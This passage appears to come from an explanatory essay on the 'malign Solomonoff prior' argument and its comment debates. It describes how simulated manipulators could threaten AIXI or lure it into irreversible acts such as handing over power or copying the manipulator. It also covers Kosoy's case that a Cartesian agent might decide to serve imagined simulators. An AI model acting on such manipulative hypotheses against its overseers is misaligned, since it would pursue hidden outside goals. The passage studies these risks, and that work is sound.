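Another commenter proposed allowing only programs below a certain length and running time, which gives a computable predictor with a similar error bound. The reply was that a realistic time limit would exclude our universe as a hypothesis. The predictor would have to rely on whatever efficient programs the search found, and one of those might have goals of its own.

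### Threats against an agent that acts

The discussion so far concerns a passive predictor. A simulated universe that ignores AIXI's actions can't influence its choices, and the same is true of Christiano's Model 2. Adversaria can affect AIXI only if the program feeds AIXI's actions into some place in Adversaria and the inhabitants react to them. The table therefore needs another entry for the pointer to that place, though an ordinary physical hypothesis needs such a pointer too.

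If the inhabitants can react, threats work better than promises. Suppose AIXI earns 0.6 per step from action 0, while ordinary programs predict 1 per step from action 1 and manipulated programs predict that action 1 will lead to a reward of 0 forever. If the manipulated programs hold more than 40% of the weight, AIXI stays with action 0 and, as with a dogmatic prior, never learns that the threat was empty. Wyeth notes in the comments that threats may stay credible longer than incentives, because the agent would see them carried out only if it deviated from its policy.

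A false promise, by contrast, fails the first time AIXI acts on it. The damage is small if AIXI can go back to what it was doing before. A commenter replied that AIXI might have to do something irreversible to get the promised reward, such as handing over power or building a copy of the manipulator.

### Whether people are open to the same argument

People also prefer simple explanations, so the argument might seem to apply to them too. In a review under Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that it applies to any sufficiently powerful agent that prefers simplicity and uses Cartesian hypotheses, which refer directly to the agent's own actions and observations. These hypotheses need extra rules to connect the laws of physics to one observer's data, and the rules are shorter if simulators focus on that observer. She imagines a being summoned by wizards to save their world. It can explain the world's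 physics without simulators, but not why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid. It concludes that simulators chose its point of view, and sets out to serve them. Matolcsi (2024) agrees in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the part about Solomonoff induction is "not particularly load-bearing".

A commenter told Kosoy that no theory about other universes would persuade him to stab his family. She answered that people already do strange things because they believe a god will reward or punish them, and that surgeons cut people open for their own good. The commenter doubted he could ever be more than 95% confident in such a theory, and asked why a capable machine would accept it if a thoughtful person wouldn't. Kosoy thought his doubt came from not yet knowing the theory, which might one day explain details such as the values of physical constants.

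He also suggested that a machine could stop and ask for help whenever its motives conflicted. Kosoy replied that the machine would never do anything if every small conflict made it stop. If it tolerated small conflicts, the manipulative hypotheses would determine its actions, because a Cartesian agent would consider them astronomically more likely than the truth.

Wyeth compares the malign-prior argument to a person who reasons, "I think, therefore God exists." This person thinks they were unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking creator made the universe and cares what they do. Wyeth had expected Solomonoff induction to reject this idea on grounds of simplicity, but now believes it gives the idea more weight than people might. He still guesses that the universal mixture "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and notes that any real robot would have to use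 an approximation, to which the argument may not apply.
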